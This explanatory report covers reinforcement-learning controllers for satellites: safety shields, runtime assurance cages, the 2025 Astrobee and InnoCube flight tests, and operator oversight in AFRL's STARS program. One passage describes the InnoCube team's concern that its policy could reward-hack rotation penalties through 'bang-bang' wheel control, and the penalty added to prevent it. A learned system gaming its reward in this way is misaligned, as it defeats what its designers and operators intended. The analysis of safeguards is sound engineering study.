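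The claim about flexibility has some support. The researchers prepared each method for a problem without failures, then removed some opportunities to collect or send data. With four satellites, the policy adapted and kept its lead over simulated annealing, whose schedule was fixed. With ten satellites over a longer period, the policy did little better than random choices once more than 20% of the opportunities were gone. With 50 or more satellites, it lost most of its advantage.

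Neither method had a completely fair test. The policy trained for only 5 to 20 episodes, compared with more than 20,000 in the work by Stephenson and colleagues. This seems very short even if the two teams count episodes differently. Simulated annealing was not rerun to make a new schedule after the failures, although the reported runs took about 20 minutes or less and an operator who lost a ground station would presumably rerun it.

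### Onboard planners that do not learn

The planners that NASA has already flown can also adapt to events. The Remote Agent controlled Deep Space One for short periods in 1999. It received goals instead of a detailed list of commands, planned how to achieve those goals and responded to faults.

The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment ran on NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite from 2003. Onboard software checked new images for events such as volcanic eruptions and floods, and the CASPER planner could then change the schedule to photograph them again. Herrmann and Schaub credit the mission's planning tools with increasing its scientific return and lowering its operating costs.

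NASA's Dynamic Targeting test in July 2025 made the response much faster. A small commercial satellite, CogniSAT-6, tilted forward to photograph the area it was about to cross, software identified the clouds, and a planner used the result to choose where to point, all in about 90 seconds. The cloud detector had learned from example images, but the planner did not use reinforcement learning.

Unlike the Colorado policies, these planners have been used in orbit. None of the studies here compares a learned policy with CASPER or the Dynamic Targeting planner on the same satellite, so it isn't clear how many more images a policy would collect. A policy is most likely to help when there are hundreds of targets and the battery, storage and turning times all affect one another, because planning on board is hardest then.

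### How a shield blocks an image

A shield checks each of the policy's choices before the satellite acts on it. (Similar checks for thrusters and wheels, which adjust continuously, are another form of runtime assurance.) The shield Herrmann and Schaub used for their harder problem works in three steps.

1. **A simplified model.** The shield ignores the targets and reduces the satellite's condition to four yes-or-no questions. Is it turning faster than about 0.6 degrees per second? Are the wheels above 60% of their maximum speed? Is the battery below 25%? Is the storage more than 95% full? The answers give 16 possible conditions.
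2. **A test.** When the policy chooses an action, the shield looks up the current condition. If every answer is no, or if the satellite is only turning too fast, the action goes ahead.
3. **A safe replacement.** In any other condition, the shield substitutes an action from a table that the researchers prepared in advance.

A fixed battery limit can't tell whether the satellite is about to enter the Earth's shadow. The shield that Stephenson and colleagues used does account for this. In sunlight, it requires a battery charge of at least

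25% + (drain expected in the shadow) − (charge expected before the shadow),

and never less than 25%. It assumes that a full orbit of sunlight would add 100% to the battery and that a full orbit without charging would use 100%. Since an orbit takes about 100 minutes, both rates come to roughly one percentage point per minute.

Suppose the satellite will enter the shadow in 10 minutes and stay there for 35. The required charge is 25 + 35 − 10, or 50%. The battery is at 45%, and the policy selects a valuable target to photograph. The shield replaces this action with five minutes of charging, by which time the target may be gone. If the satellite instead kept draining its battery at the assumed rate, it would use 45 points and run flat by the end of the shadow. If it charges until the shadow begins, it enters with 55% and leaves with 20%.

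The satellite could probably have taken the picture safely. In the simulation, its basic systems and camera together use about 42% of the battery per orbit, plus whatever the wheels need, so the assumed 100% is cautious. A shield with more accurate rates would block fewer images but leave a smaller safety margin.

### What shields did to failures and rewards

Herrmann and Schaub report that the shielded version of PPO never broke a resource limit in the 2023 comparison, but they do not give failure counts for the unshielded policies. On the two-camera problem with 45 decisions, shielded policies earned slightly less reward than ordinary PPO policies and depended more on network size.

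Shielding also made training faster, because shielded policies did not fail and the simulator has to set up a new run after every failure. But a policy trained behind a shield gets no experience of actions outside the shield's limits. Herrmann and Schaub think this helps to explain why their tree-search method did better on the harder problem. It could explore actions that crossed the shield's cautious limits without causing a failure.

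Stephenson and colleagues tested how much a policy benefits from being trained to manage power when a shield already protects the battery. They added the battery shield to a policy trained with unlimited power and compared it with policies trained to manage power themselves. With targets spread evenly over the Earth, the two kinds performed about equally well unless targets were sparse. The satellite missed about the same number of pictures during any five minutes of charging, so it hardly mattered when the shield made it charge.

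When the targets were in cities, the best power-aware policy always did better. It learned to charge over oceans and other empty regions, and often collected nearly as much as a satellite with unlimited power. The shield responds only to the battery's state, so it may force the satellite to charge just as a city comes into view.

Learning compares less favorably with a simple rule. *Reinforcement Learning for Space-to-Space Surveillance* (Huterer Prats, Schaub and Wheeler, 2025) simulates a satellite that photographs other objects in orbit. The satellite has about 12.5 hours to photograph 100 objects and send the images to the ground, but it can store only 50 images at a time. An image counts only if the object was well lit.

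The learned policy could photograph one of ten visible objects, charge, send data down or slow the wheels. The simple rule always photographed the object requiring the smallest turn, and it had no instructions for charging or sending data. Both ran behind the same shield, which forced the satellite to charge when the battery fell to 20% and to send data when storage reached 99%. If both limits were reached, charging came first. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

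| Per run | Simple rule with shield | Learned policy with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Well-lit images taken | 86.9 | 84.5 |
| Well-lit images sent down | 69.8 | 71.1 |
| Charging actions | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Shield interventions | 22.8 | 3.3 |

The simple rule took slightly more usable images. The learned policy delivered about one more per run, but the number delivered varied so much between runs that the difference could easily be due to chance. Without the limits on power and storage, the totals were also close, at 90.5 for the policy and 89.5 for the rule.

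The policy needed far fewer interventions because it had learned to manage the satellite's resources. It usually sent data to the ground while the satellite was in the Earth's shadow, when many nearby objects were also dark, and it often selected objects that let the solar panels face the Sun while the satellite took the picture. In the one run that Huterer Prats and colleagues describe in detail, the policy's images typically reached the ground within about an orbit. The rule kept its images until the storage was full. Fresher images could matter a great deal to a user, but the study does not report the average age of the images over all 100 runs.

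The shield intervened often under the simple rule because only the shield could make the satellite charge or send data. A fairer baseline would also send data whenever a ground station is in view and the satellite is in shadow. This addition would be easy to write, and it might remove much of the policy's remaining advantage.

### What a shield guarantees

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes the guarantees a shield can provide in a Markov decision process (MDP). A classical shield blocks every action that could later lead to a bad state, such as a flat battery. Any policy is then safe behind it, however badly trained, and the shield never interferes with a policy that was already safe. These guarantees hold "within the assumed model".

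The evidence for the Colorado shields is less formal. Herrmann and Schaub tuned their limits by hand and confirmed in simulation that no failures occurred. Stephenson and colleagues call their own battery shield arbitrary, though effective. They also cite separate work that used formal methods to prove that a spacecraft shield maintains its safety conditions, but such a proof still depends on the model of the spacecraft.

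The battery example shows how a shield can fail when its model is wrong. Suppose the satellite has exactly the required 50% charge ten minutes before the shadow. The shield's model predicts 60% on entry and 25% on exit. If a heater gets stuck and the drain in the shadow is 50% higher than the model assumes, the 25% reserve covers the error and the satellite comes out with 7.5%. If the drain is twice what the model assumes, the battery is flat after 30 minutes, five minutes before sunlight returns.

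The measurements can also be wrong. The shield and the policy use the same battery reading, so if the gauge read 30 points too high, both would register 50% when the battery had only 20% left. An independent voltage sensor would help with this fault, but more training would not.

Even with a correct model, absolute safety is often impossible. If a reaction wheel could fail at any time, every action carries some risk of failure, and a classical shield might block nearly all of them. Operators may prefer to accept a small probability of failure. The usual probabilistic shields check each action separately and block it if it raises the risk too much, but they can miss risk that accumulates over several actions. Ten images that each carry a 0.1% risk of a flat battery could all pass such a check, although together they carry a risk of about 1%.

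Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can solve this problem perfectly. To see why, suppose an operator accepts a 1% chance of failure. The satellite is equally likely to end up in situation A or B, and in either it can play safe or take a picture with a 2% risk of failure. A policy that takes the picture only in A, or only in B, has an acceptable total risk of 1%, but a policy that takes it in both has a risk of 2%, which exceeds the limit.

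When the satellite is in A, the shield can't observe what the policy would have done in B. If it allows the picture in both situations, it lets through the policy with a 2% risk. If it blocks the picture in A, it interferes with a policy that stays within the limit by taking the risk only there. A shield therefore can't keep every policy under the limit without interfering with some acceptable ones.

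Designers have to choose between guaranteeing a limit on risk and giving the policy more freedom to act. Heck and colleagues describe a pessimistic shield, which assumes that the policy would have acted as dangerously as possible in situations that did not arise. It keeps the risk under the limit, but in their experiments it allowed no more actions than a classical shield. Their optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible in those situations. It blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions, so the total risk can exceed the limit.

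Heck and colleagues also propose a compromise that learns from experience. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of the policy's past choices and permits each one only if the worst policy the shield would then allow stays under the limit. A new choice is blocked the first time and can become available in the next run. They show that updating the shield in the middle of a run, though more convenient, can let unsafe policies through.

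The method suits satellites in one respect, because operators already keep long records of what their spacecraft did. However, it may need a very large log before it allows many choices. The log also records only which choices the policy made, and the method still relies on the model to estimate the risk of each one. If the model underestimates the probability of a wheel failure, the shield will approve too many risky choices, however long the log is.

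### What operators still decide

When a satellite picks a new task every 45 seconds, a person has no time to approve each one. Operators instead control it by setting the imaging requests, the reward and the limits. Stephenson and colleagues expect routine work on the ground to shrink to sending new requests.

In their system, the operator gives each request a priority between 0 and 1, which is also the reward for fulfilling it. The policy receives these priorities as inputs, so an operator can change them without retraining the network. A second image for the same request earns no reward, so an operator who wants another picture of the same place adds another request.

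The priorities add up rather than rank the targets, so several low-priority targets can outweigh one high-priority target. Suppose an operator gives a flooded town a priority of 1 and four wheat fields 0.4 each. If the satellite can photograph either the town or all four fields before they go out of range, the fields are worth more, at 1.6 against 1, and a well-trained policy will skip the town. These priorities are therefore the wrong instruction if the operator wants the town photographed first in all circumstances.

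Lowering each field's priority to 0.1 is safer than raising the town's to 5. The policy was trained only on priorities up to 1, and nobody has tested how it responds to larger numbers. With each field at 0.1, the fields are worth 0.4 together, and every priority stays within the training range.

Other instructions are fixed during training. Herrmann and Schaub made delivering an image worth ten times as much as taking it. An operator who later cared more about collecting images than delivering them quickly would have to change this weight, retrain the policy and test it again. The penalty for failure also has to be set in advance, when the right value isn't obvious, so Stephenson and colleagues trained policies with five different penalties for each pattern of targets.

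Exclusions need different treatment, because a priority of zero only removes the reward for a picture, and the policy might still take it when no other action earns more. If a customer or a government has ruled out a target, the operator should remove it from the list or have a shield block it. Removing targets can't enforce a rule that the camera must never point at the Sun, because the camera could sweep across the Sun while the satellite turns between two permitted targets. Ordinary flight software controls those turns, so the check belongs in that software instead of in the tasking policy.

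## The first learned controllers flown in space

The tasking policies choose what a satellite does next, while ordinary flight software turns it. In 2025, two research teams flew learned policies that controlled the turning directly. The US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) tested one on a small robot inside the International Space Station on May 27, and the University of Würzburg tested another on a satellite on October 30. Both policies worked on real hardware after training only in simulation, but neither flight showed that a learned controller outperforms a well-tuned conventional one. Each vehicle carried separate software that could switch the policy off, and it had to do so during the space station test.

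### An earlier attempt, and who was first

Airbus had tried something more ambitious in 2022 on OPS-SAT, a small ESA satellite for testing new software. Its program, HOPAS, combined an ordinary controller with a small neural network that would adjust the controller's commands and keep learning in orbit. Carrillo Barrenechea, Karsli Terjan and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling AI-in-the-Loop AOCS Algorithms on In-Flight Hardware*, explain that an untrained network starts with random actions, so the ordinary controller had to keep the satellite steady while the network learned. Operators could also stop the experiment easily by turning off the network and leaving the ordinary controller running, according to ESA's *HOPAS (Hybrid Online Policy Adaptation Strategy)*. Learning would have taken about a day of flight, in sessions of no more than four hours.

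The network never ran in orbit. ESA's *HOPAS on OPS-SAT* (2022) describes months of delay from a corrupted file system and problems at the ground station. The link between the experiment's computer and the attitude hardware was also unreliable. The program needed a new reading every half second, but in a three-hour test some requests took up to 13 seconds, about 13% failed, and the link was down for the last hour, according to ESA's presentation of the results. In a later test, the computer sent the wheels a preset series of commands. The results were unclear, and the satellite may have turned the wrong way about one axis. The team ran out of time before it could add the network. These problems would have affected a conventional controller on the same computer equally.

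OPS-SAT therefore doesn't undermine either of the 2025 claims to be first. In *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*, Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) claim the first RL control of a free-flying robot in space, "to our knowledge", and they seem to be right.

*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) claims the first successful test of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit and says earlier work had not gone beyond simulations and laboratories. It doesn't mention the NRL robot, whose policy had controlled its orientation as well as its position five months earlier. The claim probably holds for satellites. The University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) goes further and announces that an AI "autonomously controlled a satellite in orbit for the first time". That is too broad if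 AI includes planning software, which NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite used from 2003 to change its own schedule. Earlier flights may also have gone unannounced.

### Training the Astrobee policy

NRL's experiment, APIARY, used one of NASA's Astrobees, cube-shaped robots about 30 cm across that fly through the station's air with electric fans. Astrobee's normal software estimates where the robot is from its cameras, calculates the force and torque needed to reach a goal, and works out how to drive the fans. The policy replaced only the calculation of force and torque. It took in the robot's distance and rotation from the goal, its velocity and its rotation rate, and output three numbers for force and three for torque.

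Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, describe the training. They used PPO on 10,000 simulated robots at once, with a network of two hidden layers of 64 nodes each, because the policy had to fit in less than 1 MB of memory. The reward for position had the form

reward = scale × (1 − tanh(error / threshold)),

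with a similar term for orientation and a penalty for moving or rotating fast. The tanh function rises from 0 toward 1, so a robot exactly at its goal earns the full reward and a robot one threshold away earns 24% of it. The threshold was the same error that Astrobee's software accepts as success, which is 10 cm for position. At half a meter from the goal, the robot earns less than a ten-thousandth of the full reward, so early in training it gets almost no indication of which way to go.

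This may be why Stewart and colleagues needed a curriculum, a series of training tasks that get harder. Each simulated robot began with a fixed goal and its normal mass of about 9 kg. Once it had kept its reward high for long enough, it moved to the next of 22 levels, which varied the goal's position and orientation more widely and eventually changed the robot's mass by up to 1.5 kg. A policy trained without the curriculum reached its goal in only 10% of simulated tests. The policy that later flew succeeded in 92% of runs in the simulator it had trained in.

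The team varied the mass because it didn't know whether the robot would carry a payload on the station. The standard controller already handled such uncertainty well, although doing so is one of the main arguments for RL. In a simulated undocking with 7 kg of the robot's mass removed, the standard controller's path changed slightly less than the learned policy's (an error measure of 0.03 against 0.04). With only 2 kg removed, the standard controller's path hardly changed.

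Before the flight, the team tested the policy on an Astrobee floating on air bearings over a granite table at NASA's Ames Research Center. The robot drifted sideways and rotated a little as it moved 30 cm, but stayed within its limits. It also undocked with and without a robotic arm attached.

### Seven minutes on the space station

The flight test lasted about seven minutes. Chapin and colleagues list eight maneuvers:

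1. undock by moving half a meter;
2. rotate 20 degrees one way;
3. rotate 20 degrees back;
4. move another half meter;
5. approach the dock;
6. try to dock, and fail;
7. approach again;
8. dock successfully.

During the failed docking, onboard software detected that the position error had passed a limit set for the learned policy. It switched to the standard controller, which held the robot in place. An operator then started the second attempt.

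Chapin and colleagues couldn't determine the cause from their data, but they suspect that the station's movement made the robot's position estimate wrong. If so, the policy may have been reacting correctly to bad information. The standard controller relies on the same estimate, so switching controllers doesn't fully fix this kind of fault. Switching worked here, perhaps because holding still is much less demanding than docking.

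The robot had lost its link to the ground when it docked. The operator presumably couldn't have stopped it then, which left the onboard runtime assurance check as the main protection. While the link worked, the arrangement was human-on-the-loop. An astronaut had set the robot up beforehand, but the crew did not assist with the flight.

The researchers' paper, which is the better source, reports a failed docking in a seven-minute window. Winget (2025), in the NRL publicity article *Reinforcement Learning is Making a Buzz in Space*, writes instead that the algorithms "performed flawlessly on their first attempt" in a five-minute window.

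In the undocking, the one maneuver compared in detail, the robot stopped short of the half-meter target but within the accepted error. The same policy had come closer in simulation. Chapin and colleagues also compared the flight with a simulation of the standard controller, which did better, as it had in their earlier tests. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the policy because controlling a simulated robot is easier than controlling a real one, but it gives no reason to replace the standard controller for these simple movements.

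The case for APIARY rests more on how quickly the team developed it. Winget quotes Glen Henshaw, a senior scientist at NRL, as saying that work that had previously taken years took three months. The team saved much of that time by using a robot that was already on the station, with working software and a ground copy for testing. They had also trained other robots with the same methods. Under those conditions, a conventional controller might have been ready just as quickly, and Astrobee already had one. The advantage would be clearer on a task for which nobody has a good controller, such as moving a robot while its arm handles an object of unknown mass.

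### The InnoCube policy

The Würzburg team's project, LeLaR, flew on InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite launched in January 2025 to an altitude of 520 km. InnoCube turns with three reaction wheels, one for each axis, and also has magnetic coils. The team first trained a network to use both, with the coils slowly removing momentum from the wheels. This takes more than 2,000 seconds, but the first tests had to fit within ground passes of at most 12 minutes, so the team flew only the part of the network that controls the wheels.

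This network receives 39 numbers once a second. They describe the pointing error, rotation rate, wheel speeds and magnetic field now and one second ago, along with the last wheel command and a few quantities calculated from the others. The two successive readings show how the satellite is responding. The network outputs three numbers, the torque for each wheel. The calculation takes 38 milliseconds on a small 40 MHz processor, and the network fits in a file of about 105 kB. Operators can store several networks on board and switch between them by command.

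The first maneuver, on October 30, used a version of the network trained before the satellite's operators tightened the safety limits. In training, the wheels could reach 16,400 revolutions per minute (rpm), but software on the satellite limited them to 1,000 rpm on two axes and 500 rpm on the third. The satellite still reached its target in 114 seconds and then stayed within 1 degree of it for more than four and a half minutes.

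This version had not been trained with a limit on rotation speed, so it might have turned too fast on the way to a distant target. The team trained it further to produce the version that flew in December. The extra training took a billion one-second steps, or about 32 years of simulated flight.

### A reward the policy could exploit

The reward in this second round of training depended on the pointing error and on whether it was growing or shrinking.

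| Situation | Reward for the step, before penalties |
|---|---|
| Within about 1 degree of the target | 1 to 21 points, highest when still and exactly on target |
| Farther away, error shrinking | 0 to 1 |
| Error growing, but more slowly than a second earlier | About −1 |
| Error growing otherwise | −2 to −1 |

The reward rises steeply as the error falls below 1 degree. For a motionless satellite, it is about 11 points at 1 degree and 18 at 0.1 degrees. Training therefore strongly rewarded errors well below the 1-degree target.

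Djebko and colleagues then subtracted penalties for the remaining error and for rotation, with an extra penalty for rotating faster than 10 degrees per second. But the rotation penalties could encourage reward hacking, in which a policy collects reward in a way its designers did not intend. The team was worried about "bang-bang" control, where the wheels keep switching between hard acceleration in one direction and the other. They don't explain exactly how this would earn more reward, but frequent reversals might keep the measured rotation low while the policy still makes quick corrections.

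To discourage this, the team added a penalty for changing the command from one second to the next:

penalty = 50 × (change in command)²,

summed over the three wheels. The network's commands run from −1 to 1. Swinging one wheel from one extreme to the other costs 50 × 2², or 200 points, which is far more than the policy can earn in a step. A change of 0.2 costs only 2 points. Because the penalty is squared, ten small changes are much cheaper than one large one that covers the same range.

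Despite the smoothness penalty, the policy still gave the wheels more aggressive commands in flight than the satellite's standard controller did. The team says a larger penalty could fix this but would probably also make the policy slower to correct errors.

### Training for an uncertain satellite

The team varied its model of the satellite from episode to episode, a technique called domain randomization, to narrow the gap between simulation and reality. The simulator was Basilisk, which the Colorado laboratory also uses for its tasking policies.

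In training, the team varied the satellite's moment of inertia, which measures how hard the satellite is to turn about each axis, by up to 15%. Their estimates of it from design drawings and telemetry differed by at most 2.5%. They also varied the orbit, and they varied the rotation rate at the start of each maneuver by up to 5 degrees per second in either direction.

For sensor noise, the team put a copy of the satellite's electronics in a vacuum chamber, cooled it, switched off the pumps and recorded the sensors as it warmed up. The recordings gave two kinds of error:

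simulated reading = true value + bias + random noise.

The bias stayed the same for a whole maneuver, while the noise changed at every step. The team made both 20% larger than measured, to be safe.

Some errors in the simulation arose because InnoCube turned out to be unexpectedly magnetic, so the Earth's field kept twisting it. The team planned to cancel this with two sets of coils, but decided running both at once was too risky. On the worst axis, one coil can cancel about 0.35 of the 0.46 units of magnetism, which leaves about 24%. The training had included errors of up to 25%, so the real satellite was only just within the policy's training range.

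### Results in orbit

On December 17, the policy made seven maneuvers in a row. The first was a turn of about 27 degrees from wherever the satellite was pointing, and the other six were identical 120-degree turns. Two days earlier, the standard controller had made the same six turns after a different first one. The table gives the time until all three axes were within 1 degree of the target and stayed there for at least 15 seconds.

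| Maneuver | Learned policy in orbit | Learned policy in simulation | Standard controller in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 s | 14 s | Not reached |
| 2 | 92 s | 38 s | Not reached |
| 3 | 66 s | 38 s | 66 s |
| 4 | 44 s | 36 s | Not reached |
| 5 | 96 s | 38 s | 72 s |
| 6 | 74 s | 38 s | 74 s |
| 7 | 44 s | 36 s | Not reached |

In orbit, the learned policy settled every time, but on average it took almost twice as long as in simulation. The six identical turns took 36 to 38 seconds in simulation and 44 to 96 seconds in orbit, so the simulator predicted the length of a particular turn poorly. It predicted accuracy better, as the satellite stayed within 1 degree of the target after settling both in simulation and in orbit.

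A more varied set of six turns on December 15 had a similar outcome. The learned policy settled in all six, taking 52 to 124 seconds, and the standard controller settled in two. Altogether, the policy succeeded in all 13 maneuvers. By the calculation used earlier for avoidance policies, this shows with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 21%. The maneuvers were also all on one satellite within three days.

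The accuracy figures also depend on the satellite's own gyroscopes. InnoCube has no star tracker, so its software estimated how far the satellite had turned by adding up gyroscope readings. In the vacuum chamber, a typical bias on the worst axis was about 0.08 degrees per second, which would shift the estimate by about 5 degrees in a minute if uncorrected. The team recalibrated the gyroscopes in orbit, so the real drift was probably smaller. The tests therefore show that the policy could bring the estimated error below 1 degree, but the actual error relative to a fixed direction in space may have been larger.

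### Wheels that did not respond

Most of the delay in orbit probably came from the reaction wheels, which had faults that the simulator left out.

- After being switched on, each wheel could ignore commands for up to about 20 seconds, and the three wheels often started at different times.
- Near zero speed, a wheel sometimes stopped responding for several seconds and then suddenly jumped. On December 8 this happened twice in a row, and the maneuver took 132 seconds.
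- At speeds below 350 rpm, the measured speed could be wrong. One reading jumped by about 185 rpm while the satellite's motion didn't change at all.

The team had known before launch that the wheels were unreliable at low speed. Its original network was supposed to avoid this by using the coils to help keep the wheels near 500 rpm. Without the coils, the wheels started from rest and often passed through the speeds where they were least reliable.

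The policy coped because every second it received the remaining error and issued a new command, so it could resume the turn as soon as the wheel responded again, without a diagnosis of the fault. Any conventional feedback controller also does this to some extent. It is more impressive that the faults didn't trigger strange behavior that the network had never shown in training.

Djebko and colleagues could have added the wheel faults to the simulator and retrained the policy, but they wanted to test how it handled conditions outside its training. An operator who just wanted the best controller would probably retrain it with the faults included.

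### Was the standard controller a fair rival?

InnoCube's standard controller is a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which applies a torque proportional to the pointing error minus a braking torque proportional to the rotation rate. The satellite's most demanding job required an accuracy of only 17 degrees, so the engineers had no reason to tune the controller for 1 degree. But the learned policy's reward was built around the same 1-degree limit used to score the test. Djebko and colleagues say the PD results provide context and are not a direct performance comparison.

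The published settings suggest a simple reason for the PD controller's misses. For a small error θ about the satellite's long axis, its torque is roughly

torque = 0.0008 × sin(θ/2) newton-meters.

In the training simulator, a wheel can't produce less than 0.000015 newton-meters. Around the long axis, the controller's command falls below that when the error is about 2 degrees, so the satellite could stop turning before it reached the target. On the other two axes, the controller responds five times as strongly to the same error, so its command doesn't fall below the limit until the error is about 0.4 degrees. This fits the flight data well. The largest errors were around the long axis, and the PD controller settled in every maneuver when the team relaxed the target to 1.8 degrees in one set and 2 degrees in the other.

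If this explanation is right, an engineer might fix much of the problem by strengthening the controller on one axis. Another standard remedy is to turn the PD controller into a PID controller by adding an integral term, which builds up torque for as long as an error remains. Álvarez, Caroselli and Theis (2026) used a well-tuned PID controller as the baseline in a simulation of spacecraft re-entry, and found that the best RL methods performed about as well. InnoCube's policy may still have been quicker to develop than a retuned controller, but the flight did not test this.

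### How the safety cage worked

A network that turned InnoCube the wrong way could have damaged the satellite, so the team built a safety cage around the network, following a design in a European handbook on machine learning for spacecraft. They began with a failure analysis, which lists what could go wrong and how serious each failure would be. The main danger was rotation faster than 20 degrees per second, which could strain the satellite's flexible antennas, disrupt communication and make it harder to collect solar power. A faulty controller could cause this by spinning up the wheels. Switching off fast-spinning wheels could also cause it, because their momentum would pass to the satellite, as could running the magnetic coils the wrong way for a long time.

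The cage had several limits:

| Limit | Setting in the later tests | What happened at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed | 1,500 rpm on two axes, 700 rpm on the long axis | Software capped the command |
| Wheel acceleration | 100 rpm per second | Software capped the command |
| Satellite rotation | 20 degrees per second on any axis | Monitor switched the policy off |
| Length of experiment | 15 minutes | Experiment ended |

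The monitor ran separately from the policy and compared the satellite's telemetry with these rules. It also checked the wheel speeds, in case the caps failed. Operators could change the limits by command.

The wheel-speed limit works because a wheel can only give the satellite as much rotation as it takes on itself. For a satellite that starts at rest,

satellite rotation = wheel speed × wheel inertia / satellite inertia.

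With InnoCube's figures, a wheel at 1,500 rpm turns the satellite at about 12 degrees per second. The satellite is much easier to turn about its long axis, where 700 rpm gives about 24 degrees per second and the wheel's full rated momentum would give about 175. The caps therefore ruled out the fastest spins, but the separate rotation check was still needed on the long axis, where the caps allowed the satellite to exceed 20 degrees per second.

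The acceleration limit gave the monitor time to react. At 100 rpm per second, a runaway wheel on the long axis would take almost 6 seconds to spin a motionless satellite up to 20 degrees per second. The attitude software runs once a second, so the monitor would get several readings in that time. At the wheel's full acceleration, the monitor would get only one or two.

When the monitor found a violation, it switched the policy off and put the satellite in an idle state, in which the attitude software sent no commands to the wheels or coils. After a set time, it also turned the wheels off to save power. The satellite stayed idle until an operator reset it and set up a new experiment.

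The 15-minute time limit covered failures that the team hadn't foreseen. It also needed no attitude sensor, whereas the policy and the rotation check depended on the same gyroscopes. A failed gyroscope could have given both wrong readings, but the wheel-speed caps and the time limit would still have applied. This protection became more important once the satellite could run a stored list of commands, because no one supervised the later experiments live.

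The cage never had to switch the policy off during the experiments. This is good evidence that the policy stayed well within its limits, but it also means the flight did not test the shutdown in a real emergency. Astrobee's fallback has a stronger record because it took over after an actual failure.

### When stopping is not safe

Switching everything off was safe for InnoCube because the satellite has solar panels on all four long sides. It gains more power than it uses even while tumbling, so it can wait hours for an operator. A satellite with panels on only one side might drain its battery in the same state. Astrobee needed a different response because an idle robot that was still moving could drift into a wall or equipment. It switched to a controller that held it still.

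Switching off a policy is riskier when it controls a collision-avoidance burn. If a cage switches the policy off before the burn, the satellite stays on the path that made the burn necessary. The operator may then have to wait for the next contact, work out what went wrong and plan a new burn with less time left.

Stopping a burn partway through can be even worse. Suppose a satellite is due to pass 200 m ahead of a piece of debris, and another object prevents it from moving farther ahead. The policy plans a burn that will delay the satellite by 1 km, so it passes 800 m behind the debris. If the cage cuts the burn off after one-fifth of the thrust, the delay is only 200 m and the satellite hits the debris. Other operators would also be relying on a published path that the satellite was no longer following.

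A cage for avoidance burns would therefore need a better fallback than idling. Before the burn, it could hand over to a conventional controller with a maneuver that has already passed screening. Once the burn had started, that controller might have to finish it. The cage would also need to use the other object's position to determine whether stopping a burn is safe. InnoCube's monitor could check safety from the satellite's own wheel and gyroscope readings, but a satellite avoiding a collision may have the other object's position only from a message several hours old.

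## One operator supervising several satellites

InnoCube's safety cage could switch off a learned policy, but the satellite then sat idle until an operator reset it. An operator with a dozen satellites could spend much of the day resetting them, so a larger fleet needs protection that corrects a bad command and lets the satellite keep working. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) built such protection in its Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS) program. This protection did well in simulation and laboratory tests, but there appears to be no published evidence that one person can safely supervise several satellites with it.

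### The three parts of STARS

Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, describe a hypothetical mission in which small satellites fly around another satellite and inspect it. The system has three parts:

- **Learned control.** A neural network trained with RL commands each satellite's thrust and rotation.
- **Runtime assurance.** Separate software changes any command that would break a safety limit.
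- **An operator interface.** A person chooses which network to use, sets the limits and sees what the satellites did.

The operator is on the loop, and can override the network with scripted commands if its behavior is unacceptable.

AFRL's 2024 fact sheet *Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Spacecraft (STARS)* explains that operators distrust this kind of autonomy because it is opaque, brittle and inflexible.

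The team hoped to let operators change the importance of each goal during a mission, such as by giving more weight to saving fuel. That method wasn't mature enough for the interface, so operators choose among finished networks, some of which conserve fuel more than others. They have few ways to direct the network they pick, and most of their control comes from the limits in the runtime assurance.

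### Copies of one policy

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Multiagent Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and Hobbs (2024) simulated three 12 kg satellites inspecting a fourth. The target is a sphere 10 m in radius with 100 points on its surface, some worth more than others. A point counts as inspected when it is sunlit and in a satellite's field of view. The satellites finish when the points they have inspected add up to 95% of the total value.

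Every satellite runs a copy of the same policy. A neural network has a fixed number of inputs, so adding a satellite would normally mean training a new network. Dunlap and colleagues avoided this by dividing the space around each satellite into 8 or 100 regions. For each region, the policy receives either the number of satellites there or the distance to the nearest one, so the number of inputs stays the same however many satellites take part.

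The researchers trained ten policies for each version, for 10 million steps each, and tested them with one to five satellites. With three or more satellites, every version succeeded every time. With two satellites, all but two of the versions did. No version was fully reliable with a single satellite, and even policies trained to work alone succeeded only about 90% of the time.

Policies that received no information about the other satellites also succeeded every time in groups of three or more. The satellites therefore did not need to share positions to finish the job, but sharing could save fuel. The version with distances in 100 regions consistently used little fuel, while most other versions used more as the group grew.

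These success rates measure the policy and the runtime assurance together, because the runtime assurance was there to prevent collisions. It also had every satellite's position and velocity, which real satellites would have to measure and share. The experiment had no human supervisor, and five satellites inspecting one target are easier to follow than five separate missions, so the result gives little evidence of how many satellites a person could oversee.

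### Switching and filtering

Runtime assurance for continuous commands, such as thrust, usually works in one of two ways. A switching system predicts where the network's command will take the satellite and lets the command through if the path stays within the limits. Otherwise a backup controller takes over, much as the standard controller did on Astrobee. A filtering system looks for a command that satisfies every limit while changing the network's command as little as possible.

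Hobbs and colleagues say in their testing framework that switching systems usually handle only one or a few limits and can intervene unnecessarily. A filter can handle many limits together, but it needs access to low-level commands such as thrust or torque, so it can't easily be added to a policy that only chooses where to point. STARS mainly used a filter, with switching for limits that did not fit the filter's mathematics, such as a cap on total fuel use.

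The filter relies on a control barrier function, which expresses a safety limit as a margin that must not fall below zero. For each limit, the command must satisfy

∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] ≥ −α(h(x)),

where:

- x is the satellite's state, such as its position and velocity;
- u is the command;
- h(x) is the safety margin, which is positive inside the limit and zero at the limit;
- ∇h(x) describes how the margin changes when each part of the state changes;
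- f(x) is how the state changes without any command;
- g(x) is how strongly the command affects that change;
- α is a function chosen by the designer that is zero when the margin is zero and rises with the margin.

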